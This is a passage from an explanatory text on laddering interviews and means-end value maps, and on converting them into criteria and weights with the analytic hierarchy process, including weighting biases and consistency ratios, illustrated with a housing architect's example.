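| 4 | 17 | 109 | 51 |
| 5 | 10 | 75 | 33 |
| 6 | 7 | 53 | 24 |

Pieters and colleagues chose a cutoff of 4 because the remaining 17 links included 72 per cent of all the connections that students had made. Counting links by mention or by person made almost no difference in the student data, because each student gave about three short ladders and only three students made the same direct link twice. It made a large difference in the farmer data, where 47 per cent of the links were mentioned only once but 60 per cent were each made by only one farmer, so some farmers had repeated links that nobody else made.

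Kilwinger and van Dam then compared two maps of similar size. One was based on the number of mentions, with a cutoff of 6, and had 53 links. The other was based on the number of people, with a cutoff of 4, and had 51. The map based on mentions included 15 of the 25 values and 10 of the 40 attributes. The map based on people included only 6 of the values and 15 of the attributes. Both showed nearly all the consequences.

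This happens because a person's ladders tend to converge. A farmer may start from six different attributes, reach a good harvest each time, and then repeat the same steps to the same value. Counting mentions gives more weight to those repeated steps near the top, even if only she takes them. Counting people instead favours links that many farmers share, and few of those were near the top in this study.

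Kilwinger and van Dam think the best method depends on the question. They recommend counting people and condensing little to find out how people evaluate a product, and counting mentions and condensing more to find out why they value it. This advice follows from their results, but it is awkward for a designer who wants to know the values of a whole group. Counting mentions is the better way to get values onto the map, but it can count one talkative resident's values several times. Counting people treats the forty households equally but may leave most of their values off the map.

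Many researchers probably never choose deliberately between counting people and counting mentions. According to Kilwinger and van Dam, the program LadderMap counts people, LadderUX counts mentions, and MECAnalyst offers both. They also report that the vast majority of published papers do not explain which method was used. *MECAnalysisTool* (Foolen-Torgerson and Kilwinger, 2023) provides an Excel file that turns ladders into a matrix and prepares the data for a program that draws the map. Such tools save a lot of work, but the analyst still needs to know what each one counts.

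The architect could make both maps and keep the full matrix, because the cutoff only makes the drawing legible and would remove any reason that few households share, such as the nurse's.

### Do the steps really lead upwards?

A value map has a top and a bottom because means-end theory assumes that links run one way, from attributes up to values. For example, thick walls help a nurse sleep, but her sleep doesn't affect the walls. The direction is less obvious higher up. Feeling safe at home may help someone sleep, and sleeping well may make her feel safer.

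The strongest challenge to the assumption comes from van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), who argue in *Means-End Relations* that laddering itself creates much of the hierarchy found in the answers. Because the interviewer asks "why" after every answer, each answer becomes a means to the next. A respondent who believes that confidence leads to achievement and that achievement leads to confidence has no good opportunity to say both. The forms used in hard laddering restrict people further. Most links in an implication matrix therefore point upwards, as expected, and van Rekom and Wierenga find it interesting that any point downwards.

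Earlier researchers had found quite a few ladders that loop or run from the abstract to the concrete. In one study of recycling, people wanted to avoid landfills to save the environment, and also wanted to save the environment to avoid landfills. A furniture buyer might care about a prestigious brand, which is abstract, because it guarantees a nice colour of wood, which is an attribute. Kilwinger and van Dam's farmers wanted to earn money to expand the farm, and some of them wanted to expand the farm to earn money.

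The best-known example is a loop in the weight-loss study, where self-esteem, confidence and achievement led to one another. Pieters and colleagues nonetheless considered their students' goals strongly hierarchical. They gave each goal an abstractness score, the share of its links in which it was the end rather than the means. Getting slimmer scored 0.08 and happiness 0.89. Significantly more links ran from lower-scoring to higher-scoring goals than the reverse. However, self-esteem scored 0.53, so students treated it as a means almost as often as an end. Pieters and colleagues also removed some of the evidence against a hierarchy before counting, by deleting the return link whenever a student went from one goal to a second and straight back to the first.

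The loop is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The form had room for only three reasons in a row, so no single ladder could run from self-esteem back to self-esteem. Like the chain from carbonation to belonging, the loop may combine pieces from different people, none of whom linked the values in a circle. To show that one person links two values in both directions, researchers have to ask that person about both directions.

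In their first study, Van Rekom and Wierenga held laddering interviews with 20 Dutch students about their choice of a future employer. They took the 11 concepts that the students had most often named as ends, such as feeling fine, being motivated and getting far in one's career. They then sent 1,000 students a table with these concepts as both rows and columns, and asked them to mark each cell where the row concept was a means to the column concept, so each pair came up twice, once in each direction. They received 136 complete tables.

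If the links ran one way, students who accepted a link should usually have rejected its reverse. On average, the odds that a student accepted a link were 3.3 times as high if they had also accepted the reverse. To check that this was not just because students ticked many boxes, van Rekom and Wierenga generated 10,000 random tables for each student with the same row and column totals, and compared the number of two-way pairs in the real and random tables. The students had significantly more two-way pairs than chance would produce, but they varied a lot. Of the 126 students whose tables allowed an estimate, 70 leaned towards two-way links, 45 leaned towards one-way links and 11 did neither.

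The second study followed the same plan at a Dutch software company, where 25 employees gave laddering interviews about their work. Van Rekom and Wierenga chose 24 concepts and divided them among three questionnaires to keep each one short. The three groups of respondents, 146 people in total, all showed a significant tendency towards two-way links.

These results are good evidence against a strict hierarchy, but they have limits. The students accepted about 74 per cent of all the possible links in the table, and some may have ticked whatever sounded plausible. It is easy to agree that feeling fine helps a person to perform properly (93 per cent did) and that performing properly helps a person to feel fine (96 per cent), but agreeing with a ready-made statement is not the same as giving it as a reason. Direction also still mattered for some links. Ninety-four per cent accepted that growing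 into a higher position is a means to getting far in a career, but only 54 per cent accepted the reverse.

More importantly for a designer, van Rekom and Wierenga took their concepts from the upper part of the ladders. Working abroad and working for a large company were on the students' value map, but neither was in the questionnaire. The studies therefore show that consequences and values are entangled, but they do not test whether attributes lead to consequences, the part of the ladder that an architect builds.

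Phillips and Reynolds argue that contrary findings come from studies that broke the method's assumptions. This argument has some force against studies that use a table of ready-made links, because respondents do not come up with the links themselves. Phillips and Reynolds also reclassified the codes, which is reasonable. A code such as "feel good" might cover both comfort after a meal and satisfaction with one's life. A link leading up to the second meaning and a link leading on from the first will then look like a loop, and splitting the code will remove it. But an analyst who keeps reclassifying codes until the links point upwards can find a hierarchy in almost anything.

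Neither side has settled whether the relationships in laddering data are hierarchical. Ordinary laddering cannot settle it because its questions favour a hierarchy, and the two-way questionnaire makes it easy for respondents to agree with everything. In a later version of their work, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data*, van Rekom and Wierenga (2007) conclude only that researchers should test the assumption of hierarchy each time they use the method.

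### What remains if the map is a network

If the upper part of a value map were a network, in which ideas support one another and none is the final end, the analyst could no longer justify treating whatever is at the top as the most important. The codes would still list what people care about, and the links would still show which ideas they connect.

Van Rekom and Wierenga suggest looking at a concept's centrality, which is the number of links into it plus the number out of it. They also asked the students to rate each concept's importance from 1 to 7. Average importance had a correlation of 0.74 with centrality in the questionnaire, but only −0.09 with a concept's level on the value map. Getting far in one's career was on the third of four levels and received the lowest rating. Being motivated was only on the second level, but it was the most central concept and students rated it highly.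 These correlations are rough because there were so few concepts and the average ratings all fell between 5.4 and 6.4. They are enough to show that height on the map is a poor guide to importance, but they don't justify using centrality as weights.

The links between goals appear to be worth keeping. Pieters and colleagues asked their students how much losing weight mattered to them and tried to predict the answers. The goals a student had mentioned explained 27 per cent of the variation, and the connections the student had made between them explained 38 per cent. Adding the connections to the goals improved the prediction significantly, but adding the goals to the connections did not. The sample was small, and the researchers selected the best predictors from the same data, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the result fits the idea that two people with the same goals can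 connect them differently.

Van Rekom and Wierenga still recommend laddering because it helps people put into words motives they take for granted. They suspect that an interview may move towards the most central idea in a person's network, and that asking "why" after that leads away from what matters most to her. If so, the nurse's most important answer could be in the middle of her ladder. The architect can find out by showing her the finished ladder and asking which step she would least like to give up. The architect can also reverse a few links and ask whether they still make sense. Asking about both directions for every pair of 11 concepts takes 110 questions, too many for most residents, but checking five or six doubtful pairs would take only a few minutes.

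## Turning a value map into criteria that can be compared

The architect now wants weights, but she cannot simply copy her value map into the AHP. A simple AHP hierarchy is a tree, in which each item sits under exactly one other, whereas one item on a value map can lead to several. In the wine cooler map, impressing others leads to both belonging and self-esteem. The AHP also assumes that the criteria are independent, but the map is meant to show how items depend on one another. The architect therefore has to decide which links to keep and which items people will compare. These decisions, made before any comparisons, can change the weights.

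### One feature, two values

In an invented case, residents give privacy a weight of 0.5, hospitality 0.3 and security 0.2. On the map, a separate guest entrance serves both privacy and hospitality. Its local weight, or share of importance within one branch, is 0.6 under privacy, where thick walls have the other 0.4, and 0.5 under hospitality, where a large kitchen has the other 0.5. An entryphone is the only feature under security. The architect calculates a feature's overall weight by multiplying its local weight by the weight of the value above it, and adds the results if the feature serves more than one value.

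| Feature | Both links kept | Only the privacy link kept |
|---|---|---|
| Guest entrance | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Thick walls | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Large kitchen | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |
| Entryphone | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without the second link, the kitchen rises from last place to joint first, although no resident has changed their mind.

The right column depends on whether the two links stand for two benefits. If residents want the entrance both so that visitors don't walk past their bedrooms and so that a grandmother can come and go as she pleases, 0.45 is fair. If both links only mean that visitors don't disturb the household, 0.45 counts one benefit twice. The architect can ask whether residents would still want the entrance if guests could reach the spare room quietly some other way.

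In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues advise analysts to avoid faults such as double counting and a lack of preferential independence. Preferential independence means that how much of one thing a person would give up for another does not depend on a third. Suppose a resident would pay more rent for a guest entrance only if the flat had a spare room. Adding separate scores for the entrance and the spare room would then reward a flat that has the entrance but nowhere for a guest to sleep. A single criterion, "somewhere for guests to stay", avoids this. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, notes that the independence needed for adding scores is often missing, and that analysts mostly don't check for it.

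### Keeping the links

Saaty's analytic network process (ANP) generalizes the AHP to allow links across branches and in both directions. The analyst groups the items into clusters and draws an arrow from each item to whatever influences it. For each item, people then compare the influences on it in pairs. The analyst enters the resulting weights in a table called a supermatrix and repeatedly multiplies it by itself until the weights for the whole network settle.

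Suppose a small network has two values, privacy and hospitality, and two features, the guest entrance and the kitchen. Under privacy the entrance has a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen 0.2, and under hospitality they have 0.4 and 0.6. Residents also judge how much each feature serves each value, giving the entrance 0.5 for both values and the kitchen 0.25 for privacy and 0.75 for hospitality. If the two values start out equal, the entrance scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 and the kitchen 0.40. Weighting the residents' figures by these scores gives privacy a new weight of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40. With that weight the entrance scores 0.56, and after a few more rounds the entrance stays at about 0.56 and privacy at about 0.39, whatever the starting weights.

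This handles loops such as the one between self-esteem and confidence, which a tree has to cut. But nobody in the example said directly how much privacy matters compared with hospitality. The 0.39 is calculated from the loop, and a resident would find it hard to tell whether it is right.

The ANP also requires more comparisons. A tree of four values with three consequences each takes 18 comparisons, 6 between the values and 3 within each group of consequences. If each of the twelve consequences also depends on three others, that adds 36, and if each value depends on the other three, that adds another 12. The total is then 66, not counting comparisons of whole clusters. Some of the questions would also be odd to ask a tenant, such as how many times more important quiet is to her sleep than feeling safe. For the flats, the architect would probably do better with a tree and a note of the links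 she left out.

### Choosing what to compare

Comparing every pair in a single list of *n* items takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. The 23 codes in the wine cooler map would take 253. Even the twelve consequences in the tree above would take 66 as one list, so the number of comparisons depends on both how many items there are and how they are grouped.

The architect could ask residents to compare attributes, consequences or values. Attributes are easy to picture, but weighting them fixes the solution too early. If thick walls get a high weight, she may build them throughout and never consider insulating one bedroom. People may also overweight a means when they can't see the end it serves. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe a 1987 experiment on pollution control in which participants overweighted the level of emissions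 compared with the illness that emissions cause.

Values, by contrast, can be too vague to compare. One resident may take "security" to mean locks and another a rent that won't go up, so they would be weighting different things under one name. Consequences such as "I can sleep during the day" are concrete enough to judge and still leave the architect free to choose how to achieve them. A sensible tree for the flats therefore has consequences at the bottom and values above them as headings. The architect and her engineers can judge how well each design delivers each consequence, which residents can't know.

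She should normally take only one step from each chain. If "quiet", "sleep during the day" and "fewer mistakes at work" all become criteria, thick walls are credited three times for one line of reasoning. Marttunen, Haag and their co-authors re-examined a Swiss plan for wastewater systems with 19 criteria, drawing a network of means and ends to look for this kind of double counting. Three criteria, including drain capacity, looked like means to others on the list. For instance, drains that are too small overflow and make people ill, and infections were already a criterion. But overflowing drains also damage property, so dropping drain capacity might lose something that the infections criterion did not cover.

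An item can also come off the list if the designs do not differ on it. In the Swiss case, protecting the groundwater was important, but all the plans did it about equally well. The same may be true of fire safety in the flats, if every design has to meet the same regulations. Marttunen and colleagues suggest that it can still be worth keeping such an item to show people that it was considered. When they removed six criteria from the Swiss list, the best plan changed for only one of ten stakeholders. That is reassuring about short lists, although they had picked criteria that one expert's ratings and a calculation already suggested would matter little.

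Merging items also makes them harder to weight. "Somewhere for guests to stay" requires residents to think about several things at once, unlike "a spare room". Based on their study of 61 environmental and energy decisions, Marttunen and colleagues advise looking for ways to simplify once a list has more than 15 items. In the ten cases with more than 20, over two-thirds of the items had a weight of 0.05 or less. In three of the longer lists, the five to eight least important items together had as much weight as the most important one.

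### What happens when a criterion is divided

Suppose the architect divides "hospitality" into "family can stay" and "friends can come to dinner". Together, the two parts should weigh as much as the whole did. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* by asking people to weight sets of three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives split into more attributes received significantly higher weights. This effect, called splitting bias, appeared with several weighting techniques but was somewhat weaker with those that derived the weights from overall judgments. Weber and colleagues thought that details make an objective more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

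Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that an objective with more items ends up with more weight because people begin by giving every item an equal share and then adjust too little. Pöyhönen proposes instead that people's numbers mostly express a ranking. Suppose a resident gives quiet 20 points and hospitality 10, so that hospitality has a third of the weight. If the architect divides hospitality in two and the resident again counts up in tens, quiet gets 30 and the two parts get 20 and 10. Hospitality now has half the weight, although quiet still ranks first.

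Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that the early experiments had drawn conclusions about individuals from group averages. In an example from Pöyhönen's dissertation, a group gave one objective an average weight of about 0.5 when it was a single item and 0.64 when they weighted its four parts, but one member's weights were nearly the same, at 0.77 and 0.79. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen report that dividing an item can lower its weight as well as raise it. So the bias is well established as a tendency of groups, but the architect cannot correct one resident's weights by slightly reducing the weight of every divided item.

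Warning people about this bias doesn't reliably prevent it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tried instructing and training local residents and students in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. According to Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, the bias still appeared among people who had been told to avoid it, and some students treated the task as a calculation with a right answer.

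Most of these experiments had people weight all the lowest-level items together. In the AHP, people usually weight the values first and then the items within each one, which can produce the reverse effect. Suppose security has two items, hospitality has five, and all seven matter equally. Each item should get about 0.14, so hospitality should weigh 2.5 times as much as security. But a resident who sees only the two words may rate them equally. Each security item then gets 0.25, and each hospitality item gets 0.10.

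Marttunen, Belton and Lienert call this asymmetry bias. They examined 103 sets of weights from decisions whose branches differed in size. In 71 per cent of the sets, the average item in the smallest branch outweighed the average item in the largest. The bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove the bias, because nobody knows the true weights and a value with two consequences may matter as much as a value with five.

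The simplest precaution is to give every value about the same number of consequences, as in the tree of four values with three each. The architect can also check comparisons between branches. If the results make an entryphone 2.5 times as important as having family to stay, she can ask the resident whether that sounds right.

### Why mentions are not weights

The architect's interview counts measure how often ladders ended in each value, not how important each value is. Using them as weights would save everyone time, but it would confuse the two. For example, if 30 ladders ended in security, 15 in hospitality and 5 in privacy, dividing each count by 50 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which look like weights because they add up to 1.

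Marttunen, Belton and Lienert distinguish salience, which is how easily something comes to mind, from how much it matters to a person. A feature can be salient because it is new, because the neighbours have been complaining about it, or because the interviewer's photographs show it clearly. The counts also depend on how the analyst codes the answers. If she had coded "locks" and "steady rent" separately, security might have been split into two counts of 15, neither higher than the count for hospitality. Counts are useful for deciding what belongs on the list, as long as the architect also looks at items that only a few people raised.

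### Homestays in Taiwan

*A Hybrid FMCDM Approach for the Evaluation and Selection of Homestays* (Chou, 2022) covers the whole process from laddering to weights. Chou studied what guests look for when choosing a homestay, which is a room in a local family's house. Chou planned 40 soft laddering interviews, but the results describe 50 respondents, all of whom had stayed in a homestay. Four coders reduced their answers to 23 attributes, 7 consequences and 2 values, "offer value" (roughly, getting a good deal) and "leisure and cultural value".

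Chou then shortened the list with a technique called DEMATEL. Fifteen experts rated how strongly the factors influenced one another, and Chou kept the attributes that influenced other factors more than other factors influenced them. Eleven remained, though one of them, creative surroundings, falls just short of this standard in Chou's table. Chou dropped the consequences and put five attributes under the first value and six under the second. This cut the comparisons from 253 to 26.

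The weights came from a fuzzy AHP, in which each answer stands for a range instead of a single number. "Strongly more important" becomes 1.5 to 2.5 with 2 in the middle, and the analyst converts the ranges into single weights at the end. Chou invited ten academics and ten people from the industry, but no guests, to make the comparisons and got 15 valid questionnaires, nine from academics and six from the industry. One sentence in the method section instead mentions purchasers of food-processing machinery, which seems to belong to a different study.

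| Attribute | Mentions in the guest interviews | Experts' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clean environment | 33 (joint 10th of 23) | 0.130 (1st of 11) |
| Safe facilities | 34 (joint 7th) | 0.115 (2nd) |
| Professional staff | 38 (joint 1st) | 0.113 (3rd) |
| Variety of tours | 37 (joint 3rd) | 0.068 (last) |
| Enjoying artistic creation | 15 (joint last) | 0.071 (9th) |
| Free parking | 35 (joint 5th) | Removed before weighting |

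The two columns differ a good deal. Guests may have said little about cleanliness because they take it for granted, in which case the experts' weights correct the counts. Or the experts may care about different things from the guests. The study cannot separate these explanations because the counts came from guests and the weights from experts, so both the measure and the people changed.

Shortening the list of factors adds another difficulty, because the experts' views on how factors influence one another don't show how much each factor matters to guests. Free parking was dropped and artistic creation was kept on the basis of those views, but a driver with two children might have ranked parking first.

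Chou concludes that "most consumers value a clean environment and professional service staff", though the weights show only that 15 people who study or run homestays think so. Chou hoped that the fuzzy numbers would make the results more objective, but a range around an expert's answer still reflects only that expert's opinion. For the flats, the equivalent would be to interview forty households and then ask housing managers how much each household's reasons should count. Some of Chou's experts declined to fill in the questionnaire because it was complicated, so guests might well have needed help with it. Still, the shortened list needed only 26 comparisons, and Chou could have put those to some of the people already interviewed.

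## Collecting pairwise ratings and computing weights

The architect now has a short list of consequences, grouped under a few values, and can ask residents to compare them one group at a time. For each pair of consequences in a group, she asks which contributes more to the value above them, and how much more. For the values themselves, she asks the same question about the building as a whole. Rozann Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, warns that the wording of the question can influence the answers and therefore the weights, so people need to know from the start what they are judging the items for. A ground-floor tenant might rate quiet far above a lift if she is thinking of her own flat, but the lift higher if she is thinking of the whole block.

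### The 1 to 9 scale

Thomas Saaty's scale gives each answer a number:

| Number | How the more important item compares with the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | Equally important |
| 3 | Moderately more important |
| 5 | Strongly more important |
| 7 | Very strongly more important |
| 9 | Extremely more important |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | Between two of the answers above |

Respondents can answer in words and leave the numbers to the analyst. The hospital planners in Saaty's hospice study agreed on a phrase for each pair, then looked up its number. On a questionnaire, the scale often runs from 9 down to 1 and back up to 9, with one item at each end, and the respondent marks a point closer to the item they prefer. *Measuring patients' priorities using the Analytic Hierarchy Process* describes this version.

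Respondents always rate how many times more important the stronger item is. Saaty's reason is that people use the smaller of two things as the unit. They can say that one stone is five times as heavy as another, but find it hard to judge the lighter stone as a fraction of the heavier one without first making the opposite comparison. The analyst therefore fills in the opposite comparison as a reciprocal. If quiet is 5 compared with a balcony, the balcony is 1/5 compared with quiet. Each item is 1 compared with itself. The answers for *n* items form an *n* × *n* table, the pairwise comparison matrix. The respondent supplies only the cells above the diagonal, one for each pair, so six items take 15 questions.

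The scale stops at 9 because Saaty thinks people can compare only things of roughly the same size. To cover a wider range, he puts the items into groups, each sharing one item with the next. For example, one group might contain a blueberry, a grape and a plum, and the next the same plum, an apple and a grapefruit. The analyst uses the plum's weight in both groups to put all the weights on one scale. For items that are very close, respondents can use values from 1.1 to 1.9. Some researchers shorten the scale. *Comparison of patient preferences for fecal immunochemical test or colonoscopy* used a scale from 1 to 4. Critics doubt that "strongly" means five times as much to everyone, but the calculations below treat it that way.

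### Answers that agree

Suppose the nurse says that sleeping during the day is twice as important as having family to stay, and that having family to stay is three times as important as a safe entrance. She also says that sleep is six times as important as the entrance. Each cell shows how many times more important the item in the row is than the item in the column:

| | Sleep | Family to stay | Safe entrance |
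|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Family to stay | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe entrance | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

To turn a column into weights, the architect divides each number by the column's total. The last column adds up to 10, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first column adds up to 1⅔ and the second to 3⅓, and both give the same weights. Saaty explains why with a set of stones. If we know what the stones weigh and write down every ratio between their weights, each column lists the same weights in units of a different stone.

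The architect could have calculated the nurse's third answer from the first two, since 2 × 3 is 6. For *n* items, *n* − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough to produce weights. Saaty prefers to ask for the rest as well, because the extra answers reveal when people are unsure or judge some pairs badly.

### Answers that disagree

Real answers are seldom as consistent as the nurse's. Respondents compare each pair separately, and the scale makes it hard to be exactly consistent, even for someone with settled views. Obata and Shiraishi (2026) report in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* that there are 24,137,569 ways to fill in the matrix for four items using the scale and its reciprocals, and that only 343 of them are fully consistent.

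In the hospice study, the planners judged benefits to patients 3 times as important as benefits to the institution and 5 times as important as benefits to society. These ratings imply that benefits to the institution are 5/3 times as important as benefits to society, but the planners rated them 3 times as important. As a result, the columns of their matrix give different weights for patients, with 0.65 from the first, 0.69 from the second and 0.56 from the third. Using only one column would ignore the ratings in the others, so the analyst needs a rule that uses them all.

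Saaty's rule starts from a property of the nurse's matrix. Multiplying each number in the sleep row by the weight of that column's item gives 1 × 0.6, 2 × 0.3 and 6 × 0.1. Each product is a separate estimate of sleep's weight, and all three equal 0.6, so they add up to 1.8, or 3 times that weight. The products in each of the other two rows also add up to 3 times that row's weight.

In the planners' matrix, no set of weights makes the estimates in a row agree. Saaty therefore looks for weights that keep the second half of the property, so that every row total is the same multiple of that row's own weight. The weights he reported, 0.64, 0.26 and 0.11, satisfy this with a multiple of about 3.04 instead of 3. If *A* is the matrix, *w* the list of weights and λ the multiple, then *Aw* = λ*w*, where *w* is called the principal eigenvector of the matrix and λ its largest eigenvalue. A computer can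 find them by starting with any positive weights, multiplying them by the matrix, rescaling the result to add up to 1, and repeating until the weights stop changing.

Saaty defends this rule by arguing that items can also be compared indirectly, through other items. If a respondent rates sleep above family visits and family visits above the entrance, then sleep ranks above the entrance in two steps, whatever the respondent said about the two directly. Multiplying the matrix by itself adds up all the two-step comparisons, multiplying again adds up the three-step ones, and the process converges to the eigenvector. Saaty (2001), *Decision-Making with the AHP*, argues that the eigenvector is the only adequate representation when the answers are consistent or nearly so.

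The main alternative is the geometric mean, which needs only a calculator. The analyst multiplies the *n* numbers in each row, takes the *n*th root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the planners' first row, 1 × 3 × 5 is 15, whose cube root is 2.47. The other rows give 1 and 0.41, so the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, which match Saaty's apart from rounding.

In a RAND report, *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, Crawford and Williams (1985) argued for computing weights from the geometric means of the rows. They assumed that people's errors multiply the true ratio, so that a respondent is as likely to double it as to halve it. They proved that the row geometric means give the contradiction-free matrix closest to the actual answers, measuring distance by the differences between logarithms. Under a standard assumption about how the errors are distributed,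 these weights also make the observed answers most likely.

Crawford and Williams also proved that the two rules always give the same weights for up to three items. With more items, the weights can differ, though often not by much. In their example of a buyer comparing five cars, the favourite's weight was 0.524 with the eigenvector and 0.531 with the geometric mean, and the order of the cars was the same. Rozann Saaty accepts the geometric mean as an easy approximation but advises against it for important decisions, because it can put items in a different order. According to *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (2026), the eigenvector is still the most popular rule, even though the geometric mean has strong mathematical results in its favour. The architect can compute both and look more closely if the orders differ.

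### Person A

A real respondent's answers show how much both rules can differ from a simple reading of a column. In *The four principles*, Page (2012) printed the matrix of one student, Person A, from a study of medical ethics. The student compared six principles: non-maleficence, or doing no harm (NM), justice (J), autonomy, or respect for people's own choices (A), beneficence, or helping others (B), truth-telling (T) and confidentiality (C).

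| | NM | J | A | B | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NM | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| J | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1/7 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |
| T | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Column total | 6.70 | 6.03 | 4.48 | 15.20 | 22.00 | 6.40 |

The columns disagree wildly. Autonomy gets 3/6.03, or 0.50, from the justice column, but only 1/22, or 0.05, from the truth-telling column. The two rules use all the columns and come out close to each other:

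| | Product of the row | Sixth root | Weight, geometric mean | Weight, eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 3.33 | 1.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Justice | 10 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Autonomy | 21 | 1.66 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Beneficence | 0.143 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Truth-telling | 0.0016 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Confidentiality | 6.25 | 1.36 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Both rules rank autonomy first and truth-telling last, and their weights differ by no more than about 0.02. This agreement is little evidence that the weights are right, because both rules produce weights from any completed matrix, even one filled in at random.

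### The consistency ratio

Saaty measures how far a set of answers contradicts itself by using the multiple λ. For *n* items, λ equals *n* when the answers agree perfectly and is larger when they do not. There is a short way to find it once the weights are known: multiply each column total by that column's weight and add the results. For Person A,

6.70 × 0.17 + 6.03 × 0.20 + 4.48 × 0.27 + 15.20 × 0.11 + 22.00 × 0.06 + 6.40 × 0.19 ≈ 7.76.

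The consistency index is the excess over *n*, divided by *n* − 1, which here is (7.76 − 6)/5, or 0.35. This number is hard to interpret on its own, so Saaty divides it by the random index, the average index of many matrices filled in at random from the scale, to get the consistency ratio. Rozann Saaty's averages, based on samples of 500 matrices, include 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four, 1.12 for five and 1.24 for six. Person A's ratio is 0.35/1.24, or about 0.28, so the answers contradict one another a little over a quarter as much as random ones would. The planners' ratio was 0.033.

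The consistency ratio does not show which answers conflict, so the analyst can check them three at a time. Person A rated autonomy 3 over justice and justice 3 over non-maleficence, which implies 9 for autonomy over non-maleficence, but they called those two equal. They also rated autonomy 7 over beneficence and beneficence 5 over truth-telling. That implies 35 for autonomy over truth-telling, far above the top of the scale, but they again called the two equal.

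This last answer seems to be the main source of inconsistency. The four indirect comparisons of autonomy with truth-telling, one through each of the other principles, imply ratios of 5, 15, 35 and 5, none of which is close to 1. An index that Obata and Shiraishi favour scores every group of three items by how far the direct answer departs from the implied one, then averages the scores. Four of Person A's 20 groups contain the autonomy and truth-telling answer, and they account for 55 per cent of the total score.

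### What to do with contradictory answers

The analyst can ask again, leave something out, or keep the answers as they are. The table shows how some of these choices affect Person A's eigenvector weights. The second and third rows use invented replies.

| Treatment | A | J | C | NM | B | T | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 15 answers | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
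| Autonomy over truth-telling changes from 1 to 5 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| As above, and confidentiality over beneficence changes from 5 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Leave out autonomy against truth-telling | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Asking again is best if the respondent is still available. AHP software can rank the most inconsistent answers and suggest a more consistent value for each. Saaty cautions that greater consistency does not mean greater accuracy, and that people should make only small changes that fit their understanding. A resident who sees a suggested number will probably accept it to finish the questionnaire. The architect would learn more by reading the conflicting answers back to her and asking whether they sound right.

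Person A might have had a good reason for these ratings. Page treated truth-telling and confidentiality as separate principles, although the ethical framework she used places both within autonomy. Person A rated autonomy equal to each of them. If they saw truth-telling as a form of autonomy, "equal" was a reasonable answer, and the problem was the list of principles. Saaty also recommends re-examining the hierarchy when a respondent cannot reach an acceptable consistency ratio. In the flats, a resident's odd answers about "quiet" and "sleep" may mean that the architect should combine them into one criterion.

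The third row shows the danger of changing ratings just to lower the consistency ratio. After two changes, the ratio is still above Saaty's limit of 0.10, and confidentiality has fallen from third place to fourth, below non-maleficence, even though Person A never said it should.

Leaving out one answer avoids inventing a judgment for the respondent. The usual calculation fills the gap with the value that minimizes the remaining contradictions, which for Person A is a little over 10. This also lowers λ, so comparing the result with the ordinary random index makes the answers look more consistent than they are. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) explains that the random index needs recalculating for each number of gaps. The 0.16 in the last row uses the ordinary index, so the true figure should be higher.

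Excluding a respondent entirely is more drastic. The average consistency ratio in Page's study was 0.32, and removing the most inconsistent people did not change the order or size of the average weights. That finding covers only averages in her sample, so it does not help a designer who wants to know what one household needs. In other samples, removing people who struggle with the questionnaire could change the result if they also have different needs.

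An analyst can defensibly keep the answers by reporting the ratio and relying only on findings that hold under reasonable changes to those answers. Person A puts autonomy first, justice second and truth-telling last in all four rows. The order of confidentiality and non-maleficence depends on one answer, so it shouldn't be the basis for a decision.

### Where the limit of 0.10 comes from

Saaty recommends a consistency ratio of about 0.10 or less. He argues that an error is tolerable only if it is an order of magnitude smaller than the thing measured. Rozann Saaty adds that the limit should not be much stricter, such as 0.01, because people who allowed no inconsistency could never take in new knowledge that changed their preferences. These arguments support a small limit above zero, but they do not justify choosing 0.10 over 0.08 or 0.15.

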